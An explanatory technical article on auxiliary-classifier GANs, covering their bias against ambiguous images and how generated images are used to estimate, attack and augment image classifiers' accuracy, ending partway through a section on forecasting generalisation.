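# Testing, attacking and augmenting image classifiers with AC-GAN images: what the evidence shows

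## How an AC-GAN makes labelled images, and three uses for them

An auxiliary classifier generative adversarial network (AC-GAN) is a neural network that makes new images of a requested kind. Given the label "7" and some random numbers, an AC-GAN for handwritten digits outputs a picture that, if training went well, people will read as a seven. Because each picture comes with a label, it is useful for work on image classifiers, which are networks that assign pictures to classes. Researchers use generated pictures to estimate how often a classifier errs, to search for pictures it gets wrong, and to enlarge its training set. All three uses are complicated by the fact that generated pictures differ from real ones and sometimes don't match their labels.

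The simplest example is MNIST, the standard collection of digit images. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. A researcher fits a classifier to the training images, then measures its accuracy on the test images, which were not used in fitting. The classifier under study is called the target classifier, f, and f(x) is the digit it predicts for image x. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) reports 98.4% accuracy for one MNIST classifier, or 160 mistakes on the test set. That is not many to study, and someone would have to collect and label any new real digits, whereas a generator can produce as many images as a researcher wants.

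### The two networks and their objectives

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image. (*Conditional GAN*, a tutorial for the Keras software library, uses 128 numbers for MNIST digits.) The discriminator takes either a real image from the training set or a fake one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. In a conditional GAN, the generator also takes a class label y, which gives control over which digit appears in the image g(z, y), unlike in a plain GAN.

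In the first conditional GANs, the discriminator received both the image and its label. In the AC-GAN, which dates from 2016 and is described in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2017), the discriminator receives only the image and must also predict its class. The part that predicts the class is the auxiliary classifier. It is hardly a separate network. For ten classes, the discriminator's last layer has eleven outputs, ten for the classes and one for real or fake.

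Training uses two quantities. Write S for the source of an image (real or fake), C for its class and c for the class its label gives. Then

L_S = E[log P(S = real | X_real)] + E[log P(S = fake | X_fake)]

L_C = E[log P(C = c | X_real)] + E[log P(C = c | X_fake)]

where E is an average over images and P is a probability that the discriminator side outputs. L_S is high when that side tells real images from fake ones, and L_C is high when it assigns each image the class on its label. The discriminator side maximises L_S + L_C. The generator maximises L_C − L_S. The two therefore pull against each other over real and fake, and pull together over class.

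The generator has no influence on real images, so only the two X_fake terms affect its training. It is trained to make images that the discriminator does not mark as fake and that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class. The second goal rewards images that the auxiliary classifier can classify easily, which biases the generator towards making them.

The latent vector, z, has to determine everything about the image that the label does not. Odena and colleagues showed this with birds. When they changed only the requested species and kept z fixed, the position, layout and background stayed much the same.

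### One training step for a requested "7"

Suppose training is at an early stage. The program draws the label 7 and a random z, and the generator returns 784 grey values that form a rough vertical stroke with a smudge at the top. The discriminator side gives this image a 0.9 probability of being fake, and for its class a probability of 0.5 for 7 and 0.35 for 1. (The numbers here are invented. A real step averages over a batch, which in Odena and colleagues' experiments held 100 images.)

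The program updates the discriminator side first, adjusting that network's weights to raise L_S + L_C over real and fake digits together. The rough seven contributes log 0.9 + log 0.5 to the total, so the adjustment pushes both probabilities up. The second push is odd because the image may look more like a 1 than a 7, yet the update still trains the auxiliary classifier to label it 7, the digit the program requested. Song and colleagues avoided this by training their AC-GAN with an objective in which the auxiliary classifier's own updates use only real images.

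Then the program freezes the discriminator side and updates the generator. For this image, L_C − L_S is log 0.5 − log 0.9, or about −0.59 in natural logarithms. The program calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise that figure, then works backwards to find how to adjust the generator's weights. If the next attempt has a bar across the top, and the probabilities move to 0.7 for fake and 0.8 for 7, the figure rises to about 0.13. The generator receives no training images directly, so all its information about real sevens comes through the discriminator side's gradients.

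*Image Generation Models*, a survey (Shirvani, 2026), explains that the discriminator rejects early fakes so easily that the generator gets almost no gradient from minimising log P(fake), so programmers often have it maximise log P(real) instead. For the rough seven, with P(real) at 0.1, this change makes the gradient at the real-or-fake output nine times as large. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it maps many latent vectors to the same image, a failure called collapse.

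Training an AC-GAN on digits takes little compute. According to Debian's *mnist_acgan.py*, an archived Keras example script, good images appear after about 15 passes through the data, at four minutes a pass on an older graphics card. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. Odena and colleagues found that quality fell as they added classes, so they trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten classes each.

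### What researchers use now

Few people would choose an AC-GAN for image quality today. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as the dominant approach to image generation. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise, and a class-conditional one takes the label as an input at each denoising step. Conditional GANs are still used, but mostly without the auxiliary classifier. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) uses a projection discriminator, which takes the label as an input and returns one score by adding a term for realism to a term for how well the image matches the label.

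Generated images are usually scored by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Hyun and colleagues list an FID of 6.95 for BigGAN, a well-known earlier GAN; 2.18 for their own GAN; and 2.06 for SiT-XL/2, a diffusion-type model that needs 250 sampling steps where a GAN needs one. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, have since reached 1.29 in a single step without adversarial training.

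These scores are a limited guide to how well a generator suits classifier testing. FID is usually computed on all the images together, ignoring their labels, so a generator that drew a 1 for every requested 7 and vice versa would score no worse. GANs also keep a practical advantage in searching for failures. Hyun and colleagues point to their small latent vectors (64 numbers, for example) and single-pass generation, which make it easy to adjust z and look at the result.

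### Two classifiers and two labels

These experiments involve two classifiers. The auxiliary classifier is part of the AC-GAN and helped train the generator. The target classifier f is normally a separate network, trained on real images, that had no part in the GAN's training. If the auxiliary classifier labels an image generated as a 7 correctly, that is weak evidence that the image shows a 7, because the generator was trained to produce images that this classifier would label that way.

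The requested label is the y given to the generator. The human label is the class that people see in the picture, and it serves as the ground truth. Song and colleagues determined it by a majority vote of five crowd workers. An image is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the domain, for example as a digit rather than a scribble. The generator has preserved the label when a valid image's human label matches its requested label.

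Odena and colleagues graded their ImageNet generators by giving the samples to Inception, a separate classifier already trained on real photographs, and counting how often it returned the requested label. It did so for 10.1% of the samples, compared with 81% of real training images at the same resolution. They took the gap as a measure of how far the generators still had to go, which seems right, since Inception had a good record on real photographs. But someone using the same samples to test Inception would get the same result and could conclude that the classifier fails on nine images in ten. The figure alone doesn't show which network is at fault. With MNIST, where generated digits mostly look fine, there are fewer disagreements and it is much less obvious which network to blame.

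### What each use can establish

The first use is as a test set of random samples. The researcher draws many pairs of z and y, generates the images and counts how often f returns the requested label. That share, called the synthetic accuracy, is meant to support a claim about the percentage of digits f gets wrong.

Disagreement with the requested labels is an unreliable measure of a classifier's error rate, because the generator sometimes draws a different digit from the one requested. Suppose the classifier f returns the requested label on 950 of 1,000 images, an apparent error rate of 5%. People then check the 50 disagreements and find that in 30 of them the generator drew another digit, which f read correctly. That leaves 20 errors, or 2%. The 950 agreements can also hide errors. If an image requested as a 7 looks like a 1 to people but f calls it a 7, it is counted as a success. Even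 when people have checked every image, the result is an error rate on the digits that this generator draws. The rate on real digits will be different if the generator draws neater sevens than people do, or draws each digit equally often when the real mix is uneven. Such a mismatch between generated and real images and labels is called distribution shift.

Latent search requires less, because it only has to show that a failure exists. The researcher fixes the requested label at 7 and adjusts z step by step until f's prediction changes. If people still see a 7, the image is an unrestricted adversarial example, which is any image that people classify correctly and f does not, however far it lies from existing images. One valid image with the right human label is enough to prove that a failure exists, and distribution shift does not refute this, though it may affect how much the failure matters.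 The search cannot give an error rate, because it is designed to find mistakes and passes over images that f gets right. If it succeeds from 900 of 1,000 starting points, that 90% does not directly measure how f performs on ordinary digits.

Most work on adversarial examples starts from a real image instead. A small-perturbation adversarial example is a correctly classified image plus a change too small to alter what people see, but large enough to alter the prediction. On MNIST, a common limit lets each pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the score behind the prediction is roughly linear in the 784 pixels, an attacker can shift each one in the direction that pushes the score towards a wrong answer, and the small effects add up. The small limit also means that the altered image keeps its original label, since a faintly altered 7 is still a 7. An image generated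 from scratch has no original to take a label from, so Song and colleagues had to pay people to judge what theirs showed.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs chosen to make it fail. For each batch, the program searches within the pixel limit for changes that raise the classifier's error, then updates the classifier on the altered images with their original labels. The same method can also be applied to images found by a latent search, provided their labels are right.

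The third use is to add generated images to the training data, whether they come from a search or are random samples. To test the claim that this improves performance on real data, the researcher trains one classifier with the extra images and one without, and compares them on real test images. The researcher doesn't have to prove beforehand that the generated digits match the real distribution or that every label is correct, because the comparison measures the harm as well as the benefit. A stricter test trains a classifier on generated images alone and measures its accuracy on real images, which is called the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). Judging the images by eye is a poor substitute for either test. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) warns that a generator whose samples look good may still produce little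 variety within a class or be of little use for the downstream task.

The comparison is reliable only if the generator is trained without the test images. Song and colleagues trained their AC-GAN on all of MNIST, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker could obtain plenty of images. The Keras tutorial also combines the training and test sets. This is reasonable for an attack, but in an augmentation experiment it would leak information about the test images into the training data, which could account for some of the measured improvement.

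## Theory: which images an AC-GAN tends to leave out

The class term in an AC-GAN's objective favours images that are easy for the auxiliary classifier to label. Some real digits are harder: some sevens look like ones, and a few could be read as either. If a generator produces fewer of these hard digits than people write, a target classifier's accuracy on generated digits will tend to overstate its accuracy on real ones.

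### Label uncertainty in the class loss

Let a(y|x) be the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to label y for image x. The generator's class loss is the average of −log a(y|x) over generated images and their requested labels. Write Q for the joint distribution of those images and labels, and P for the distribution of real images and theirs. Q(y|x) is then the chance that a generated image x came from a request for y. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y|x) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

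−E_Q[log a(y|x)] = H_Q(Y|X) + E_Q[log (Q(y|x) / a(y|x))]

The first term, H_Q(Y|X) = −E_Q[log Q(y|x)], is a conditional entropy that measures how uncertain the requested label is once the image is known. It is zero if each image could have come from only one label, and log 2 (about 0.69) if each image is equally likely to have come from either of two labels. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the auxiliary classifier's probabilities equal Q(y|x) and positive otherwise.

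The loss on real images also splits into H_P(Y|X) and a divergence. The data fix H_P(Y|X), so the classifier can lower this loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones. The generator, however, can change H_Q(Y|X) because it makes its own images. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traces the bias to this difference. A generator can lower its class loss by making only images with obvious labels, even when many real images are ambiguous.

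*Class-Distinct and Class-Mutual Image Generation with GANs* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves. The real points are fixed, so the classifier has to learn that the classes overlap. But the class loss doesn't keep generated points in the overlap, and the AC-GAN tends to learn two separate classes.

### Two overlapping intervals

Suppose each "image" is a single number. Class A is uniform on [0, 2], class B is uniform on [1, 3], and the two are equally common. Half of all real points fall between 1 and 2, where either class is equally likely. No classifier can do better than guess there, so the best possible one mislabels half of those points, or 25% of all points. One such classifier labels everything below 1.5 as A and everything above as B.

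If a generator draws A only from [0, 1] and B only from [2, 3], every point still belongs to its class, and the same classifier's error rate on these points is 0%.

Leaving out the overlap also pays in the class loss. If the auxiliary classifier has learned the true probabilities, a faithful generator's class loss is half of log 2, about 0.35, and the evasive generator's is zero. The discriminator pushes the other way, since it can detect that points between 1 and 2 are missing. With an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises

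2 JS + λ w log 2

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the real and generated points, w is the share of generated points in the overlap, and λ is the weight on the class loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w(1.5 − w) / ((0.5 + w)(1 − w)) = 2^(−λ)

At λ = 0, the share of generated points in the overlap, w, is 50%, as in the real data. At λ = 1, the weighting in the original AC-GAN, w is 22%, and the classifier errs on 11% of generated points. At λ = 2, w is just under 10%. So at any positive λ, a perfectly trained generator would place a smaller share of points in the overlap than the real data does, but it would still place some there.

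In a 2017 workshop poster, *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, Shu, Bui and Ermon had already created much the same situation with MNIST digits. Class A contained zeros and ones, and class B contained zeros and twos. Half of all the images were zeros, and each zero was equally likely to be labelled A or B. The share of zeros among generated images began to fall as soon as the class weight rose above zero, and beyond a weight of 2 the AC-GAN generated almost none. This loss of zeros is somewhat more severe than in the idealised calculation.

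They found a milder version of this on ordinary MNIST. Some people write a 1 with serifs, which makes it look more like a 2, and the AC-GAN never generated a 1 like that. Its images also had a higher Inception Score than the real digits, 9.94 against 9.80. This score rises when a classifier is confident about each image and its predictions cover the classes evenly, with a maximum of 10 for ten classes. The higher score suggests that the generated digits are easier to classify than the real ones, so they may be a poor test of a classifier.

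### A perfect match between images is not enough

Even a very good discriminator can't completely remove the problem, because an AC-GAN's discriminator judges images without their labels. Gong and colleagues proved what happens in the extreme case where the generated images, taken all together, match the real ones exactly. If the auxiliary classifier is held fixed, the generator with the lowest class loss gives each image a single label, the one that the classifier ranks highest.

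The proof follows from the class loss for a single image, which is a weighted average of −log a(y|x) over the labels, with weights Q(y|x). This average is lowest when all the weight is on the label to which the auxiliary classifier gives the highest probability. If the classifier gives an ambiguous digit a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, a generator that reproduces those proportions has an average loss of 0.67 on that digit, compared with 0.51 for a generator that draws it only when asked for a 7.

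In the interval example, a generator could keep all the points between 1 and 2, but use those below 1.5 only for A and those above 1.5 only for B. The discriminator would have no basis for telling the generated points from real ones. The classifier that cuts at 1.5 would again misclassify none of the generated points and 25% of the real ones.

The proof assigns a label to each image separately, without requiring the label totals to match how often the program requests each class. Adding that requirement would move the boundaries between classes, but each image would still have one label, except in ties.

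In *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that the images already match. They showed that the generator's class loss still contains H_Q(Y|X) even with the best possible auxiliary classifier trained only on real images, as in Song and colleagues' AC-GAN. Training the classifier this way therefore doesn't remove the bias.

In the original AC-GAN, the auxiliary classifier also learns from generated images. Hou and colleagues showed that the best classifier then blends the two sources:

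a(y|x) = (p(x, y) + q(x, y)) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the real and generated densities. If the generator had already learned the real distribution, the blend would equal the true probabilities, and the generator's class loss would still contain the entropy term. Further training would push it away from the right answer. This establishes that a faithful generator doesn't stay faithful, but it leaves open where the generator ends up.

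The interval example suggests that training the auxiliary classifier on generated images can make the problem worse. If it trains only on real points, it gives each class a probability of 1/2 between 1 and 2, so splitting the overlap at 1.5 doesn't lower the generator's class loss. Once it also trains on generated points from the split, it gives the requested label a probability of 3/4 there. The class loss per point in the overlap then drops from 0.69 to 0.29, so the loss now favors the split.

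### Repairs and their measured effects

Gong and colleagues' fix, TAC-GAN, adds a second classifier, trained only on generated images to predict the requested label. The generator's loss rises when this classifier predicts correctly. An optimal second classifier outputs exactly Q(y|x), so its average log-probability is −H_Q(Y|X), which cancels the unwanted term. Gong and colleagues tested this on digit classes that shared zeros, as in Shu and colleagues' experiment. As they raised the class weight from 0.5 to 3, the AC-GAN generated fewer and fewer zeros, while TAC-GAN's share stayed close to the real 50%.

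Gong and colleagues also reported large gains on photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the FID fell from 82.45 for AC-GAN to 7.22 for TAC-GAN. This gap probably overstates how much the missing term helps, because the AC-GAN used a class weight of 1, and their own tests showed that AC-GAN needs a very small weight to score well. Hou and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 for AC-GAN on the same dataset, with their own training set-up, and measured an FID of 11.24 for AC-GAN and 10.38 for TAC-GAN.

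*Unbiased Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE* (2020) also restores H_Q(Y|X), but does so using MINE, which estimates mutual information with a neural network. H_Q(Y|X) equals the entropy of the labels, which is fixed, minus the mutual information between image and label.

Hou and colleagues argued that cancelling the entropy is only half a repair. With both classifiers at their best, the class part of TAC-GAN's objective is

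KL(Q_XY ‖ P_XY) − KL(Q_X ‖ P_X)

where XY marks images with their labels and X marks images alone. The minus sign means that the second term favours images unlike the real ones. This sounds worse than it is. The difference can never be negative, and it is zero for a faithful generator, so the full objective still has the right optimum. The weakness is that the class part is also zero for any generator whose images carry the right label probabilities, however unevenly it samples them. All the pressure to match the real images has to come from the discriminator. When Hou and colleagues removed the real-or-fake loss, TAC-GAN failed to recover three overlapping bell curves.

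Their own method, ADC-GAN, recovered them. It gives the classifier two outputs for each class, such as "real 7" and "fake 7". When asked for a 7, the generator is trained to raise the log-probability of "real 7" and lower that of "fake 7". With an ideal classifier, the first log-probability minus the second equals log (p(x, y) / q(x, y)), which is negative for images the generator draws too often and positive for those it draws too rarely. The class part of the loss, on its own, then reaches its minimum only when the generated images and labels match the real ones.

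The remaining repair addresses a different fault. *Rebooting ACGAN* (Kang, Shim and colleagues, 2021) found that AC-GANs with many classes often collapse early in training, and traced this to exploding gradients. The auxiliary classifier compares a vector of image features with a weight vector for each class. The gradient for a class's weights is the feature vector multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. Early in training those errors are large, especially with many classes, and nothing limits the length of the feature vectors. The classification updates become so large that the discriminator learns mainly to tell classes apart and learns little about the difference between real and fake images.

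Rescaling every feature vector to length one was enough to prevent the early collapse. Kang and colleagues' full method, ReACGAN, also compares each image with images of other classes in the same batch and ignores pairs that are already easy to tell apart. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ReACGAN lowered the FID from AC-GAN's 96.04 to 27.10. The same generator trained without labels scored 76.15, so adding the auxiliary classifier had made the FID worse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, AC-GAN was nearly as good as ReACGAN, with an FID of 8.45 compared with 7.88.

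Hou and colleagues later compared AC-GAN, TAC-GAN, ReACGAN, ADC-GAN and the projection discriminator on CIFAR-100, using the same code and the same form of real-or-fake loss. Per-class FID compares generated and real images within each class. Recall estimates the share of real images that resemble something the generator can make.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Per-class FID (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
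|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 21.65 | 168.87 | 0.365 |
| TAC-GAN | 12.56 | 134.75 | 0.602 |
| ReACGAN | 12.52 | 140.47 | 0.598 |
| ADC-GAN | 10.73 | 103.78 | 0.702 |
| Projection discriminator | 10.96 | 108.08 | 0.681 |

AC-GAN had the lowest recall but the highest precision, 0.758, which means that its images resembled real ones at least as often as any other method's. The theory predicts this pattern of believable images that cover too little of each class. ReACGAN's recall was lower than ADC-GAN's, which also fits Hou and colleagues' objection that ReACGAN stabilises training without correcting the objective. The ADC-GAN team ran these tests itself, and ADC-GAN's lead over the projection discriminator is small, so dropping the auxiliary classifier looks about as effective as repairing it.

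### Odena and colleagues' ImageNet generators

The measurements in the original AC-GAN work fit the theory less well. If a generator leaves out ambiguous images, its samples should be easy to classify, yet Inception classified only 10.1% of the ImageNet samples correctly. This may be partly because each of the 100 AC-GANs covered just ten classes. Its auxiliary classifier only had to tell a class from nine others, whereas Inception chose among 1,000, so Inception could misclassify an image that the auxiliary classifier got right. But Inception classified 81% of real images correctly, and that gap is so wide that many of the samples must have been poor. These generators were far from the optimum that the theorems describe.

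Odena and colleagues also measured diversity, because a generator that memorised one good picture per class would score very well on Inception accuracy. They used MS-SSIM, a similarity score from image compression research that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for pairs that look more alike. For each class, they averaged it over 100 random pairs of samples. They claim in their abstract that 84.7% of classes show "diversity comparable to real ImageNet data".

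The test behind that claim is weak because a generated class passed if its average similarity was below 0.25, the figure for the least varied of the 1,000 real classes. A class could pass with 0.24 even if its real photographs averaged 0.05. The overall means are more informative, at 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. By this measure the generated images were much more alike, even though most classes passed.

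In the classes that failed, the loss of variety looks more like mode collapse than the entropy bias. The entropy bias removes ambiguous images, so classes that lost variety because of it should be among the easiest to recognise. Mode collapse can leave a generator repeating images that are hard to recognise. Odena and colleagues found that 74% of the low-diversity classes had an Inception accuracy of 1% or less, while 78% of the more diverse classes exceeded 1%.

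Odena and colleagues trained the same network on between 10 and 100 classes and tracked the same ten classes each time. Average similarity quickly passed 0.25 as the number of classes rose, and they had no well-supported explanation. Adding classes may increase the overlap between them, which the entropy argument requires, but it also makes the exploding gradients that Kang and colleagues describe more likely.

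An experiment by Gong and colleagues helps to separate the two kinds of failure. They combined AC-GAN with PacGAN, a general remedy for collapse that shows the discriminator several images at once so that it can detect fakes by their repetition. AC-GAN's FID on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.45 to 20.94, while TAC-GAN with PacGAN reached 6.79. Collapse therefore accounted for much of AC-GAN's poor score there, but apparently not all of it.

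### From the theorems to a trained network

The proofs show which way the class loss pushes a generator, but little about how far a real one moves. They assume some combination of an ideal discriminator, an ideal or fixed auxiliary classifier, and a generator flexible enough to produce any distribution. A real generator trains for a limited time, and implementation details, which the proofs don't cover, can matter more than the objective. For the same AC-GAN objective on ImageNet, Kang and colleagues list an FID of 184.41 from Gong and colleagues' experiments and 26.35 from their own code, a sevenfold difference.

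An AC-GAN can also fail when the classes do not overlap. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (Dinh, Seo and colleagues, 2022) considers two classes that lie on separate vertical line segments. It proves that, even with a perfect discriminator, gradient descent can settle on the wrong distribution for certain generators with one adjustable parameter. These generators are far simpler than any image model, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

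For a ten-class problem, the average effect may be small. In Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with the same loss as in the table, recall was 0.652 for AC-GAN and 0.688 for ADC-GAN. But AC-GAN's recall fell to 0.004 with a least-squares real-or-fake loss, so the result depends on the particular training run. Even a good average is weak evidence that a generator covers rare styles. For example, 1s with serifs make up a small part of MNIST, so a generator could omit all of them with little effect on its overall recall or FID. A target classifier that misreads these 1s would then pass a test on generated digits because the test would include none of them.

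## Random samples as a test set: estimating a classifier's accuracy

Synthetic accuracy is the rate at which the target classifier f agrees with the requested labels. It can differ from f's accuracy on real images because some generated images have wrong labels and the rest may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. There is a simple bound on the error from wrong labels, which is useful in practice, and another on the error from differences between generated and real images, which is usually too loose to give a meaningful guarantee. Yet in experiments with good generators, synthetic accuracy has predicted test accuracy surprisingly well.

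### Wrong labels

Let d be the share of generated images on which f disagrees with the requested label, e the share on which f disagrees with the human label, and m the share whose human label differs from the requested one. (This assumes that people can assign every image a class, so scribbles have to come out first.) On a correctly labelled image, disagreeing with one label means disagreeing with the other. The two rates can therefore differ only because of the wrongly labelled images:

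|e − d| ≤ m

Suppose f disagrees with the requested label on 10% of images, and 6% of images have wrong labels. The true error rate on these images then lies between 4% and 16%. It is 4% if f gives every wrongly labelled image the label a person would, because 6 of the 10 points of disagreement are then correct answers. It is 16% if f returns the requested label on every wrongly labelled image, because those 6 points are then errors counted as correct, and they add to the 10 points of disagreement.

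Checking only the disagreements can narrow this range a great deal. Suppose people look at them and find that f was right on half, or 5% of all images. The other half are real errors, also 5% of all images. The half that f got right accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points of wrong labels, so f can have agreed with a wrong label on at most another 1% of images. Its true error rate is therefore between 5% and 6%. The researcher still needs human labels on a random sample to get the 6% figure.

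Wrong labels distort the accuracy estimate most when f is accurate. If 6% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that labeled every image as people do would have a synthetic accuracy of 94%, and one that made some of the same errors as the generator could score higher. The MNIST classifier in Song and colleagues' work misclassified 1.6% of real test digits, so wrong labels on 2% of generated digits could affect its synthetic accuracy more than all of its own mistakes.

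### Differences between real and generated images

Now suppose that every label is right. The total variation distance between the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of images A:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

The images that f misclassifies form one such set. P gives that set a probability equal to f's error rate on real images, and Q gives it f's error rate on generated ones, so the two error rates differ by at most TV(P, Q). This requires that people label an image the same way whether it is real or generated. With wrong labels included, the bound becomes

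|real error rate − d| ≤ TV(P, Q) + m

If the total variation distance were 0.05 in the example above, the real error rate could be anything from 0% to 21%.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible set A. For the two overlapping intervals in the previous section, the distance between the real points and the points from the generator that avoids the overlap is 0.5, but the error rates differ by only 0.25. For photographs, the bound is often close to useless. If a detector correctly identifies 95% of real images and 95% of generated ones, the set of images it marks as real has probability 0.95 under P and 0.05 under Q, so the total variation distance is at least 0.9.

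Current generators also have this problem. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four recent text-to-image models, none of them GANs. A detector distinguished the generated images from the photographs with almost perfect accuracy, although many of the generated images look photorealistic.

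Chang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *G2R Bound*, ran into the same problem with a standard bound from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that face data unlike their training data. Its distance term takes the worst case over every pair of classifiers that a network could represent. Once the network is flexible enough to tell real from generated images, that term reaches its maximum. Their replacement considers only f and one reference classifier h*, the one with the lowest total error on real and generated images:

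real error of f ≤ generated error of f + λ + |D_Q − D_P|

Here λ is the error of h* on real images plus its error on generated ones, and D_P and D_Q are the rates at which f and h* disagree on real and generated images. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If f is wrong on a real image, then either h* is wrong there too or the two classifiers disagree. The same inequality shows that D_Q is at most the error of f on generated images plus that of h*. This bound can be much tighter, but estimating it requires labelled real images, both to train h* and to measure λ, so it is more useful for explaining a gap between real and generated error than for estimating accuracy without a real test set.

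Using a different distance between the real and generated images wouldn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the real points lie on a line and the generated ones on a parallel line 0.001 away. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.001. But the total variation distance is 1, and a flexible enough classifier could be right everywhere on one line and wrong everywhere on the other. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's output can change from one image to the next. If the classifier is confidently right on a generated image, it must also be right on real images close by. It can still be wrong on real images that are not near any such generated image.

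### Kinds of image that the generator never makes

If the generator makes some kinds of image too often and others too rarely, the researcher can try to correct the proportions. Let p and q be the real and generated densities. Then

real error rate = E_Q[(p(x) / q(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y}]

where the last factor is 1 if f is wrong and 0 otherwise. If sevens with a crossbar make up 4% of real digits and 1% of generated ones, each generated example counts four times.

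This works only if q is above zero wherever p is. Suppose that 1s with serifs make up 2% of real digits and the generator never draws one, so there is no image to give extra weight to. If f misreads all of these 1s and 1% of all other digits, its real error rate is 2.98%, but the reweighted estimate is 1%. Generating a million more digits would only make the 1% more precise. A researcher would need real digits to learn that 2% were missing, but could then report a range for the error rate, from 0.98% if f reads all the missing digits correctly to 2.98% if it misreads them all.

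Odunlami and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two classifiers agree on everything the generator can produce, no test on generated data can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere. As an extreme case, they trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

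They acknowledge that nobody would get a network like that by accident. They also trained 90 ordinary networks, from 14 families, on generated images alone. For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated test images also tended to make more on real ones, with an r² (the share of variance that a straight line accounts for) of up to 0.92. They attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of network designs and training methods to favour some solutions over others, but leave open why it works so well. A high r² doesn't mean that the two error rates were equal, since the rate on real images could be consistently higher.

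### Forecasting test accuracy with a GAN

Classifiers are more usually trained on real images. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a classifier's accuracy on synthetic images could predict its test accuracy. They trained a conditional GAN on the classifier's own training set, sampled labelled images with the same mix of classes, and used the classifier's accuracy on those images as the prediction. Neither the GAN nor the classifier was trained on test images.

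They recommend generating at least as many images as the training set contains, which makes sampling error negligible. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and 50,000 generated images, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so almost any larger error in the accuracy estimate is due to the generator.

The main experiment used classifiers of many designs, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, with various learning rates and other settings. For each of the two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used a single BigGAN trained with DiffAug, which applies random changes such as shifts to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them.

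Using a classifier's accuracy on synthetic images as an unadjusted forecast of its test accuracy gave an R² of 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet. This R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared forecasting error to the variance of the test accuracies. The root-mean-square error was therefore about 44% of the standard deviation of test accuracy across classifiers on CIFAR-10, and about 29% on Tiny ImageNet.

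Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.851 on CIFAR-10 and 0.803 on Tiny ImageNet. If there are no ties, these values mean that synthetic accuracy put about 93% and 90% of pairs of classifiers in the right order. The ranking was better on CIFAR-10, but R² was worse. This can happen because shifting every forecast by the same amount can lower R² without changing the ranking. A good ranking is therefore enough for choosing between classifiers, but not for estimating their error rates.

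Zhang and colleagues also used DEMOGEN, a public collection of trained classifiers with known test accuracies. It contains 216 Network-in-Network models and 216 ResNets for CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets for CIFAR-100. Here they used the known accuracies to fit a straight line that predicts test accuracy from accuracy on synthetic images. The earlier methods in the comparison use margins, which measure how far training images lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. The figures are ten-fold R², which measures how well the line predicts test accuracy for classifiers held out from the fit.

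| Basis of the forecast | Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (margins) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Spectrally normalised GAN | 0.993 | 0.869 | not tested |
| Self-Attention GAN | 0.991 | 0.897 | not tested |
| BigGAN | 0.986 | 0.904 | 0.991 |
| BigGAN with ADA | 0.989 | 0.928 | not tested |
| BigGAN with DiffAug | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.993 |

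ADA is another way of augmenting images during GAN training. Every GAN beat the earlier methods. The fitted line wasn't essential either, since the unadjusted forecasts from BigGAN with DiffAug had R² values between 0.928 and 0.995. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also list an adjusted R² of 0.981 for BigGAN with DiffAug. This figure looks like a misprint, because the adjusted and ten-fold figures for the other four GANs differ by less than 0.01.

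### Where the forecasts did worse

A 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, was a harder test. Entrants had to forecast the gap between a network's training and test accuracy from the trained network and its training data. Zhang and colleagues' forecast was the network's training accuracy minus its accuracy on synthetic images. A higher score means the forecast adds more information about the gap to what the training settings already provide.

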